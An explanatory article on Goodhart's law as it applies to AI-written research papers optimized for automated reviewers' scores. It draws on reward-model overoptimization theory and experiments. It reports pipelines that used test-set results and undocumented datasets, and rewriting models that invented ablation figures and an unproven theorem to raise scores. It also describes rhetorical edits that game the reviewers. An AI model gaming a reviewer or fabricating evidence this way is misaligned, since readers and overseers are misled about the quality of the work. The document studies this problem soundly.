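# Goodhart effects when AI-written papers are optimized for an automated reviewer's score

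## How research pipelines use reviewer scores

An AI research pipeline is a series of programs, most of them calls to a large language model, that turns a research topic into a finished scientific paper. The last step is often an automated reviewer, a language model prompted or trained to read the paper and return a written review with numerical ratings. The overall rating is the reviewer score. Developers quote this score to show how good their systems' papers are. Some also optimize for it, using it to choose between drafts, guide revisions or train the model that writes.

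People want high-quality papers, with correct results, evidence that supports the claims, novelty and significance. Quality is slow to establish, so pipelines optimize the reviewer's score as a proxy, or measurable substitute. To check whether the score still tracks quality, a study needs a gold measure, a separate and more trusted assessment such as expert ratings or an audit of errors.

### From idea to review

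*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative pipeline, the AI Scientist, which works in four phases. Language models first propose ideas and search the literature to discard any that are too similar to existing work. They then write code, run experiments and keep notes. In the third phase, a model turns the notes and plots into a conference-style manuscript. In the last, an automated reviewer receives the PDF and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and lists of strengths and weaknesses. It does this five times, and another model call merges the five reviews into one, acting as the area chair who weighs referees' reports at a conference.

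Automated reviewers are built in different ways. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), covers OpenReviewer, a small model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. It also covers systems that split the work among several models and systems trained by reinforcement learning. Some reviewers search the literature before they judge novelty.

The reviewers differ less in what they receive. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) point out in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that language-model reviewers evaluate only the final paper. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) gave their reviewers only the text and tables of each paper, with every figure reduced to its caption. Reviewers in these setups don't see the code, logs or discarded runs, and some faults are visible only there.

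Luo and colleagues ran two open-source pipelines on a synthetic task that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Both pipelines occasionally generated their own datasets or used a subsample of the ones provided, without documenting this in the finished papers. Both also used test-set results to help choose which experiments to report, although researchers are supposed to leave the test set alone until the end. A language model asked to detect such faults was right in 51% of cases when given only the paper, which is about chance level if the cases are evenly split, and in 74% when also given the logs and code. A stronger reviewing model might do better with the paper alone, but it would still lack the information in the logs.

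### Three uses of the score

This invented example illustrates all three uses. A pipeline investigates whether blurring some of the training images makes a small image classifier more accurate, and it writes four drafts. The automated reviewer gives draft A a 4, draft B a 6, and drafts C and D a 5 each. Draft B claims that blurring "consistently" raises accuracy by two percentage points, but the pipeline ran that experiment only once, and the draft omits this. For draft C, the pipeline ran the experiment five times, found an average gain of half a percentage point with no gain in two of the runs, and reported all of this. Draft C is more trustworthy than draft B but has a lower score.

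Best-of-n selection means producing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Here n is four and the pipeline keeps B. The pipeline uses only the top of the reviewer's ranking, and a choice among four drafts carries at most two bits of information. Selection can favour a draft that happens to contain something the reviewer scores highly, but it cannot write new sentences or repair old ones. A larger n gives it more unusual drafts to choose from.

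Selection alone can greatly improve a system's reviewer results without any change to the papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports on a system that ran three times on each of five research tasks. An automated reviewer accepted 6 of the 15 papers, but 4 of 5 when only the strongest run on each task counted. People can also do the selecting. The three papers that the authors chose to present in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) averaged 5.75 from an automated reviewer, while the full set of generated papers scored lower.

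In a revision loop, the pipeline revises a paper in response to its review and submits the new version for another review. Hatzel and colleagues write this as a recursion, which in simplified form is sᵢ₊₁ = μ(sᵢ, rᵢ), where sᵢ is the paper after i rounds, rᵢ is the review of that version, and μ is the editing step. Suppose the reviewer's criticisms of draft B are that the gain could be noise and that the introduction is thin. The pipeline might bring the score to 7 by running the experiment four more times, finding a smaller gain of half a point, and correcting the text. It might also bring the score to 7 by adding a confident paragraph on robustness and polishing the introduction.

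Written criticism gives a pipeline far more information than a ranking does, because it identifies the passages that lowered the score. Whether the pipeline uses that information to fix the paper's flaws or to make the paper more persuasive depends on what the editing step, μ, is allowed to do. In AppliedScientist (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026), μ can include new code and experiments, while other loops allow only changes to the text. The guiding reviewer is the reviewer whose comments or scores steer the work.

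The most far-reaching use of reviewer scores is to train the writing model. Developers collect many scored drafts, pair them up (B preferred to C, B preferred to A), and adjust the model's weights so that text like B becomes more probable. Vats and colleagues describe CycleResearcher as forming such pairs from the scores of a companion model called CycleReviewer. The reviewer then plays the same role as the reward model in chatbot training, which is trained to predict human preferences and whose output is used as the reward. Each pair provides only one bit of information, but developers use thousands of pairs, and the result stays in the weights. If drafts like B keep winning, the model will tend to write "consistently" about results from a single run, even in papers unrelated to blurred images and with no reviewer present.

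### Goodhart's law

The worry about all three uses is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law is in a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, deals with the troubled years after the UK authorities changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. A blog post titled *Goodhart’s law* (2018) reproduces what reads as his own later account, in which central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures they had chosen.

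Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The version most people now repeat, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularizing it.

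Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer appears to predict conference decisions about as well as people do. The team compared its verdicts with the decisions of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Human committees reached 66% in a NeurIPS experiment that sent the same submissions to two committees.

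The automated reviewer, though, errs more toward acceptance than the human committees do. It accepted 45% of the rejected papers in the older set and 52% in the newer one, against 17% for the committees. The comparison is rough, since the papers came from two different conferences. Still, false acceptances are a problem when the score becomes a target, because a pipeline that optimizes for high scores can favor papers that the reviewer wrongly accepts, and there seem to be plenty of them. Hatzel and colleagues make the more general point that once authors optimize for language-model reviews, the reviews may stop reflecting quality even if they did at first.

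### What can happen to quality

Optimizing the score can have three outcomes, all of which occur in the blurring example. If the pipeline reruns the experiment and corrects the claim, both score and quality rise. If it only polishes the introduction, the score rises but quality stays the same. If best-of-four selection picks draft B over draft C, the score rises from 5 to 6 but quality falls.

The mathematical literature describes closely similar outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi refine this scheme, writing M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Optimization then means keeping only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and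 raising m. For papers, this means discarding everything that scores below 5, then below 6, then below 7. The average quality of the remaining papers at each step is E[G | M > m].

- With no Goodhart effect, the average climbs to its maximum, and score and goal stay positively correlated among the papers that remain.
- In the benign case the average still climbs to its maximum but the correlation fades to zero. A very high score still marks a good paper, though it no longer helps to tell two high scorers apart.
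- In the weak case the average stays below some ceiling short of the maximum.
- In the strong case the average sinks to its minimum.

Under these definitions, a Goodhart effect counts as weak if the papers' quality drops part of the way and stays there, though anyone relying on the papers would call that a loss.

A single run can also pass through more than one outcome. Early revisions may fix real mistakes, while later ones may have little left to improve except wording. Overoptimization means continuing past the point where the gold measure stops rising or begins to fall. The reviewer's score can't reveal that point because it is still rising. *Embedded Agency* adds that a proxy may appear to work under weak optimization and then fail under strong optimization, so a reassuring result from best-of-three selection does not show that the proxy will work in a long training run.

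### Gold measures and their gaps

Everything therefore hangs on the gold measure, and none of the available ones is very good.

Expert ratings are the obvious choice, but they are noisy. Across the 984 submissions to a language-technology venue that Hatzel and colleagues studied, human reviews of the same paper correlated at only 0.264 on the overall score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for rejected papers (0.408, from only 26 papers with more than one review) than for accepted ones (0.210), which suggests that reviewers recognize a poor paper more reliably than they rank good ones. Hatzel and colleagues also cite the NeurIPS experiment, in which one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. More raters per paper would average out some of the noise. But experts usually read the same manuscript as the automated reviewer, so adding raters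 would not reveal what the manuscript omits, such as the fact that the experiment in draft B ran only once.

An error audit tests correctness directly by checking a paper's claims against its results and, where possible, its code and logs. Figures from Luo and colleagues show that the audit's accuracy depends heavily on access to the code and logs, but even with the full record, their automated auditor got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong. An audit also reveals little about novelty or significance, so a correct but pointless paper passes.

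Some studies count the criticisms that a revision resolved, as Vats and colleagues do for AppliedScientist. This count is usefully specific, since readers can check each stated fault against the new version. However, it covers only the faults that a reviewer raised. It leaves out any new mistakes that the revision introduced, and if nobody asked how often the pipeline ran the blurring experiment, it leaves out that question too.

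The easiest check is a held-out reviewer, a second automated reviewer whose output the writing system never sees. Vats and colleagues used one called Stanford Reviewer. A held-out reviewer helps detect gains that appear only in the score of the reviewer guiding the system. This is a real risk because, as Hatzel and colleagues found, agreement with human reviews varies substantially across models and prompts. But a held-out reviewer can't catch a weakness that both reviewers share. Both read the manuscript without the logs, and both may have learned from similar human reviews. Two scores rising together are therefore weaker evidence of quality than they seem, although a held-out score that fails to rise with the guiding score is fairly strong evidence of a problem.

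### Better written or better supported

Review forms ask for separate presentation and soundness scores, and the distinction matters for any experiment that edits papers. Presentation is how clearly a reader can follow the work, while soundness is whether the methods are right and the evidence supports the claims. A presentation-only edit changes wording, framing or structure but leaves the methods, data and results alone. If such an edit makes a muddled paper clear, a higher presentation score is warranted because the paper is better written. On the face of it, the soundness score should not change, because the underlying research is the same.

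There are two exceptions. The first is an edit that narrows a claim. *ScientistOne* reports that some rejected papers make claims that contradict their own data, such as "sub-millisecond latency" next to a results table that gives 7.9 milliseconds. Correcting that phrase repairs a real defect in soundness without changing any data. The second is an edit that states something relevant that the old text omitted or obscured, such as the number of runs. The research is the same, but the reviewer can now judge it properly, and its estimate of soundness may fairly go up or down.

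Apart from these cases, a soundness score that rises after a presentation-only edit is a sign that the reviewer is rewarding prose. The overall score is harder to interpret because it combines presentation with everything else. Clearer writing may justify a half-point rise, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell whether the science contributed to it.

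## What theory and reward-model experiments predict

To find the point where optimization stops helping, a study has to measure quality repeatedly as optimization pressure increases. Expert ratings of papers are too slow and noisy for that. Researchers who study reward models avoided this problem by treating a second model's scores as the true quality, and their results are the best starting point for predicting what happens to reviewer scores.

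### An experiment with a free gold measure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the setup of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions. A language model answers an instruction and a reward model scores the answer. The reward model normally learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Gao and colleagues replaced those people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as better. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

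The team then optimized the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights step by step to make high-scoring answers more probable. They could look up the gold score at every stage with almost no effort. They scaled the gold scores so that the unoptimized model had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the unoptimized model's average.

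Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The fall is an average over many questions, and single questions can differ. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", using a proxy with 12 million parameters. Its gold score was 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado and its swirling debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55.

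### KL divergence

Samples and training steps are different units. To put the two methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here Q is the original model's distribution over answers and P is the distribution after optimization. The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as P concentrates on answers that are rare under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a paper-writing model overstates its results in 10% of drafts before optimization and in 50% after. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

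For best-of-n selection the divergence depends only on n. Rank every answer the model could give by proxy score, and let u be the percentile of the selected answer, from 0 to 1. A random answer has a uniform u, while the best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The definition then gives log n + (n−1)·E[log u], and E[log u] for the best of n is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For four drafts this is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. Wahi (2026) follows Beirami and colleagues in giving it as an upper bound in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which compares ways of optimizing against a flawed score. Treating it as an upper bound is safer for papers, since a reviewer that rates on a 1-to-10 scale produces many ties.

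### The two curves and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

- best-of-n selection: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a is roughly the initial gain per unit of distance, and b is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses that gain. Both depend on the proxy, and their values for one method do not apply to the other.

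The best-of-n curve is a parabola, ad − bd². Its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward peaks at a²/(4b). One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). The peak height is b·e^(a/b − 1). The gain disappears at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so this curve falls more slowly relative to its climb. Gao and colleagues don't trust the second formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

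The following example uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25, for best-of-n selection.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The first ten samples bring most of the benefit. Going from 10 to 147 adds only 0.17, and going from 147 to 10,000 loses 0.19. The selected answers would still be better than random ones until d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. With coefficients like these, a developer who picked n carelessly would waste a lot of computing but lose little quality.

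The best-of-n formula is worth taking seriously within its own setting. The team chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the gold scores when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

### What else moved the curves

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimization against them did less damage. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter writer gained less than a 1.2-billion one because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

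Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold reward, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure when the methods differ. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Developers who train on a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model being trained and its starting point, to keep the two close. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on the divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a penalty can limit over-optimization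 but cannot raise the gold score that a system reaches at a given divergence.

Replacing the proxy during optimization should help more. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives k·(d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k)), which is b·d·log k more than a single run achieves. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their fit but did not test it.

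Some methods train on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on a summarization task, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Performance again rose and then fell as the allowed divergence grew. Runs with a loose limit on divergence often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a parabola in d did too, so the rise and fall seems better established than either equation.

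### Choosing among papers with a noisy score

The gain from keeping the highest-scoring of n papers can be estimated with a simple model. In this model, quality Q and reviewer score S are measured in standard deviations from the system's own average and are assumed to be jointly normal with correlation r. Then Q equals r·S plus a remainder that is independent of S and averages zero, so the expected quality of the selected paper is r times its expected score. That expected score is 1.54 standard deviations above average when n is 10 and 2.51 when n is 100.

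Two 2026 correlations with human ratings give a plausible range for r, from 0.15 in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* to 0.57 for the AppliedScientist reviewer of Vats and colleagues.

| r | Expected quality, best of 10 | Expected quality, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.43 |

Choosing from ten papers gains about as much as moving from the 50th percentile of the system's output to the 59th at r = 0.15, or to about the 81st at r = 0.57. Larger samples are a poor substitute for a better reviewer, because a pipeline with r = 0.15 would have to choose among hundreds of millions of papers to match the gain from choosing among ten at r = 0.57.

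The two correlations can't be compared directly, because the lower one pairs individual AI scores with individual human scores, while the higher one uses the mean human rating of each paper, which averages out some of the disagreement between people. The correlation also depends on the reviewing model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which used 50 conference papers, one model's scores correlated with the mean human rating at 0.62 and another's at about zero.

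Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. The correlation with quality could be higher than these figures, because noise in the human ratings lowers the measured correlation. It could also be lower, if the same superficial features raise both human and model ratings.

A bigger worry is that researchers measured both correlations across submissions from many different authors, while a pipeline chooses among papers from a single system, often on a single topic. Such papers probably differ less in quality, while the reviewer's noise stays the same. If quality had half the standard deviation it had in the study that found 0.57, the correlation would drop to about 0.33, and the gain from best-of-ten would fall from 0.88 to 0.25 of that study's standard deviations. Real data show some sign of this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) splits papers by acceptance, which makes each group more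 uniform. For one reviewing system on submissions to the ICLR conference, the correlation with human scores was 0.06 in one group and 0.37 in the other, while a variant of the system had reached 0.61 on the two groups together.

The normal model predicts that a selected paper's quality will fall short of its score. A paper selected from a hundred at r = 0.57 has an expected score of 2.51 but an expected quality of only 1.43. As long as r is positive, though, expected quality rises with the score, so selecting harder does not lower it. Accordingly, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak Goodhart's law when the error is normal. In the notation of the best-of-n curve, this model has a of about 1.3r and b of about zero. If harder selection does lower quality, the cause must be something the normal model leaves out.

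### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

The effect just calculated is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, optimization moves into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or conditions may change beyond some point. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that may learn to prefer ever longer answers because longer answers were always better in its training data. An automated reviewer could similarly learn to reward ablations,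 experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributed, and so favor a paper with forty trivial ones over a paper with six that may indicate careful work.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone directly changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, careful researchers may tend to write clearly, which would make clear writing a sign of sound work. Rewriting a muddled paper makes it clearer but doesn't improve its experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example is a teacher who changes students' grades.

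The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims, such as an author who knows which reviewer a conference uses and writes to score well with it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this kind of behavior, and they advise caution in extrapolating their curves to systems that are capable of it.

Selecting among finished drafts is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants. A revision loop can also produce the causal variant, because it changes the paper itself. Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant is mainly responsible for the decline in their experiments and for most of b. They think the regressional variant explains why a is smaller than the corresponding slope of the proxy score.

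### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

The distribution of the error also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy into goal and error, as Majka and El-Mhamdi do. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

If the error in a paper's score is independent of quality and light-tailed, huge errors are so rare that a very high score still points to a good paper. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under somewhat stricter conditions and with no upper limit on quality, the expected quality of the selected papers grows without bound as the score threshold rises. If the error is independent but has a much heavier tail than quality does, a very high score more likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary paper. Expected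 quality then falls back to the average before selection, but not below it, as the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case strong Goodhart because score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. This is consistent with expected quality falling back toward the average. During that fall, a higher score means a worse paper, even though the selected papers are still no worse than random ones.

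The KL penalty also fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed. A model can make its average reward arbitrarily high by putting slightly more probability on outputs with very large errors, while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normal, and so were one reward model's scores for random strings. The other model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards but found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the original model and gain only 0.026 in reward.

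These measurements suggest that errors are light-tailed. Under the theorem, if such errors are also independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed should not happen. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, and that the features that inflate the score also make answers worse. They leave open that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

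For automated reviewers, dependence between error and quality looks like the more relevant explanation. A score from 1 to 10 is bounded, so it can't have the unlimited errors that the heavy-tail theorem assumes. Its errors can easily depend on quality, however, as when a reviewer rewards confident claims and the confident drafts have the thinnest evidence.

A small example from Wahi shows how severe this can be. A system has five possible outputs, with exact values for each.

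| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scorer is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of the output, but it badly overrates the rare d and e. Best-of-n selection raises average quality from 0.31 without selection to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8. Beyond that, it increasingly picks d and e, and quality falls to 0.29 at n = 100, slightly worse than a random draw, and to about 0.10 at n = 1,000.

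The correlation between score and quality in this table is 0.93. A developer who checked the scorer on ordinary output would think it was very good, but best-of-100 selection would still do harm. The normal model would have predicted steady gains, and this error is a much stronger reason to be careful with that model than the correlations of 0.15 and 0.57.

Wahi's second scorer has the opposite fault. It gives a score of 0.90 to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. Picking the higher-scored of just two outputs already lowers average quality, to 0.18. But the correlation between score and quality is −0.43, so even a modest validation study would catch the problem. Rare errors are harder to find than common ones like this, but they do harm only when n is large.

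### Data, distance and the location of errors

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) extend this work by studying how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They find that with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The formula combines two limits. First, if the true rewards of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root in the early part of the earlier curves. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't support more than picking the best of those, and this limit grows only with √log M. A sensible K therefore grows with log M, and a larger K risks overoptimization without raising the second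 limit.

Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n selection up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls after it.

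Wahi compares optimizing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its persistent prompt, and shows that a method that moves a system less can be more dangerous. In a three-output example, a policy 0.013 nats from the base has a larger gap between score and true value than one 0.280 nats away, because the nearer policy shifts probability toward the one output that the scorer overrates.

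Limiting how far optimization shifts the distribution of papers gives only a weak guarantee about the scorer's average error. If the scorer's errors lie within a range of width w, a shift of K nats in KL divergence can increase the average error by at most w√(K/2). For best-of-ten selection, this limit is 84% of w.

Limits on editing offer even less protection. Capping the number of changed words in a prompt doesn't cap the divergence, since one new line can alter everything a model writes. Wahi describes a production case in which a changed prompt adopted the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This was a single incident, not a controlled experiment, and Wahi's framework adds no new model runs. Still, a paper optimized for an automated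 reviewer's score might similarly gain by adopting the phrases the reviewer prefers, without getting any better.

### From reward models to reviewers

A reviewer score resembles a reward model's output closely enough for the general warning to carry over. The numbers carry over much less well.

The most reassuring difference is that the paper pipeline draws far fewer samples. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers per question, whereas the pipeline in *ScientistOne* ran three times on each task. Choosing the best of three shifts the output distribution by only 0.43 nats of KL divergence. In the normal model, this raises quality by 0.13 standard deviations at r = 0.15 and 0.48 at r = 0.57. Three drafts will seldom include one that exploits a rare flaw in the reviewer, so the most likely result is a small, disappointing gain. But if the reviewer overrates something the system does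 in half its drafts, even choosing the better of two can lower quality.

The number of revision rounds, unlike the number of samples in best-of-n selection, gives little idea of how far optimization has moved the output from what the system would normally write. In best-of-n selection, finding a text that the system would produce once in a million attempts takes about a million samples. Always producing that text corresponds to a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the system's original distribution. Given a written review that points out a missing paragraph, the system can produce such a text in a single round. Three rounds of revision may therefore move the output much farther than choosing the best of three drafts.

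As in the blurring example, this directed search can improve the science or only make the prose more persuasive. Gao and colleagues didn't study any method that receives written criticism, so we can't tell from their curves which effect is stronger.

Many automated reviewers are also general language models working from a prompt, with no preference data, so they have no M to put into the formula of Aouad and colleagues. In the experiment where b shrank as the proxy reward models grew, the gold model read exactly the same text as the proxy, so a proxy with enough capacity and data could in principle learn to agree with it. A reviewer that never receives the code and logs can't do the same, however large it is.

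A prompted reviewer usually stays fixed unless someone rewrites its instructions or replaces the model, so it misses the gain that comes from retraining a reward model between rounds of optimization. Reviewers trained on human reviews, such as OpenReviewer, are closer to reward models in this respect. Reward-model ensembles are a direct precedent for averaging the scores of several reviewers.

The hardest difference to overcome is that nobody seems to have measured a gold curve for papers. Without one, we can't estimate a and b or tell whether the peak comes after the second revision or the two-hundredth. Measuring the curve would take many human ratings. Suppose that selection improves papers by 0.23 standard deviations of a single human rating, as predicted for best-of-ten at r = 0.15. With one rating per paper, a study would need about 300 selected papers and 300 unselected ones to have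 an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. That would confirm only one point on the rising side of the curve. Detecting the decline would probably take more papers, because the curve is flat near its peak and the differences there are even smaller. The curve would also measure human ratings, which may not match quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, since a gold model trained on human preferences can differ from what people really want.

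## Rewriting experiments with the science held fixed

Experimenters can study reviewer scores without measuring a gold curve by changing only a paper's presentation, so that better science can't explain a higher rating for soundness or contribution. They need two versions of one paper and an automated reviewer to score both, but no panel of experts. In the terms of the reward-model experiments, the gold score stays constant by design, so any rise in the reviewer score creates a gap between the two.

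This reasoning has the exceptions already described, for edits that narrow an overstated claim or supply a missing detail. It also depends on the edits leaving the science unchanged, which the studies enforce in different ways. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) let its system rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The system could also rephrase the description of methods and results without changing the facts, but it could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Hatzel and colleagues used a separate model call to check that each edit belonged to a list of permitted types. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructed the rewriting model to preserve the science and used software to check that items such as citations, labels and code had survived, but the software did not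 check whether the sentences kept their meaning.

### A single rewrite

The easiest way for an author to seek a higher score is to ask a language model to rewrite the paper once. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei, Koyejo and Hovy, tested this and called it paper laundering. A model received a paper's full source text and an automated review of it, then rewrote the paper for about $0.25. The experiment used 60 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026 and 24 conditions, which combined four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two plus Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a 10-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

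Noise probably doesn't explain that average. The team picked the papers at random and counted every rewrite, including those that scored worse, so lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out.

We can be less sure that the science stayed fixed. The prompts asked the model to add missing content and deepen the experimental analysis, although it couldn't run any experiments. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly changes of style, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper now included an ablation with invented accuracy figures, and another included a new theorem without a proof. In those two papers the score rose while quality fell, which is worse than quality staying flat. Because the five papers were picked for their large gains, we can't infer from them how common such inventions were among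 the 60, or how much of the 0.45 they account for.

The rewrites increased hedging as well as emphasis. Per paper, they added about 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29, and they added 34 emphatic words such as "robust" and removed 23.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) isolates the effect of confident wording by comparing 504 ICLR 2026 papers with more confident and less confident rewrites. All six automated reviewers scored the less confident versions below the originals. The more confident versions scored higher than the originals with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and not significantly differently with the other two. Optimizing against any of these reviewers would therefore tend to remove hedges, including those that the evidence warrants.

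Li and colleagues extended this idea by drawing 120 ICLR 2026 submissions evenly from six bands of human rating and having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one twelve times. Each rewrite changed one of six features of the writing in one of two opposite directions, such as making claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five automated reviewers then scored the results under a standard and a strict prompt. Comparing opposite versions of the same paper cancels out any effect that rewriting has regardless of direction.

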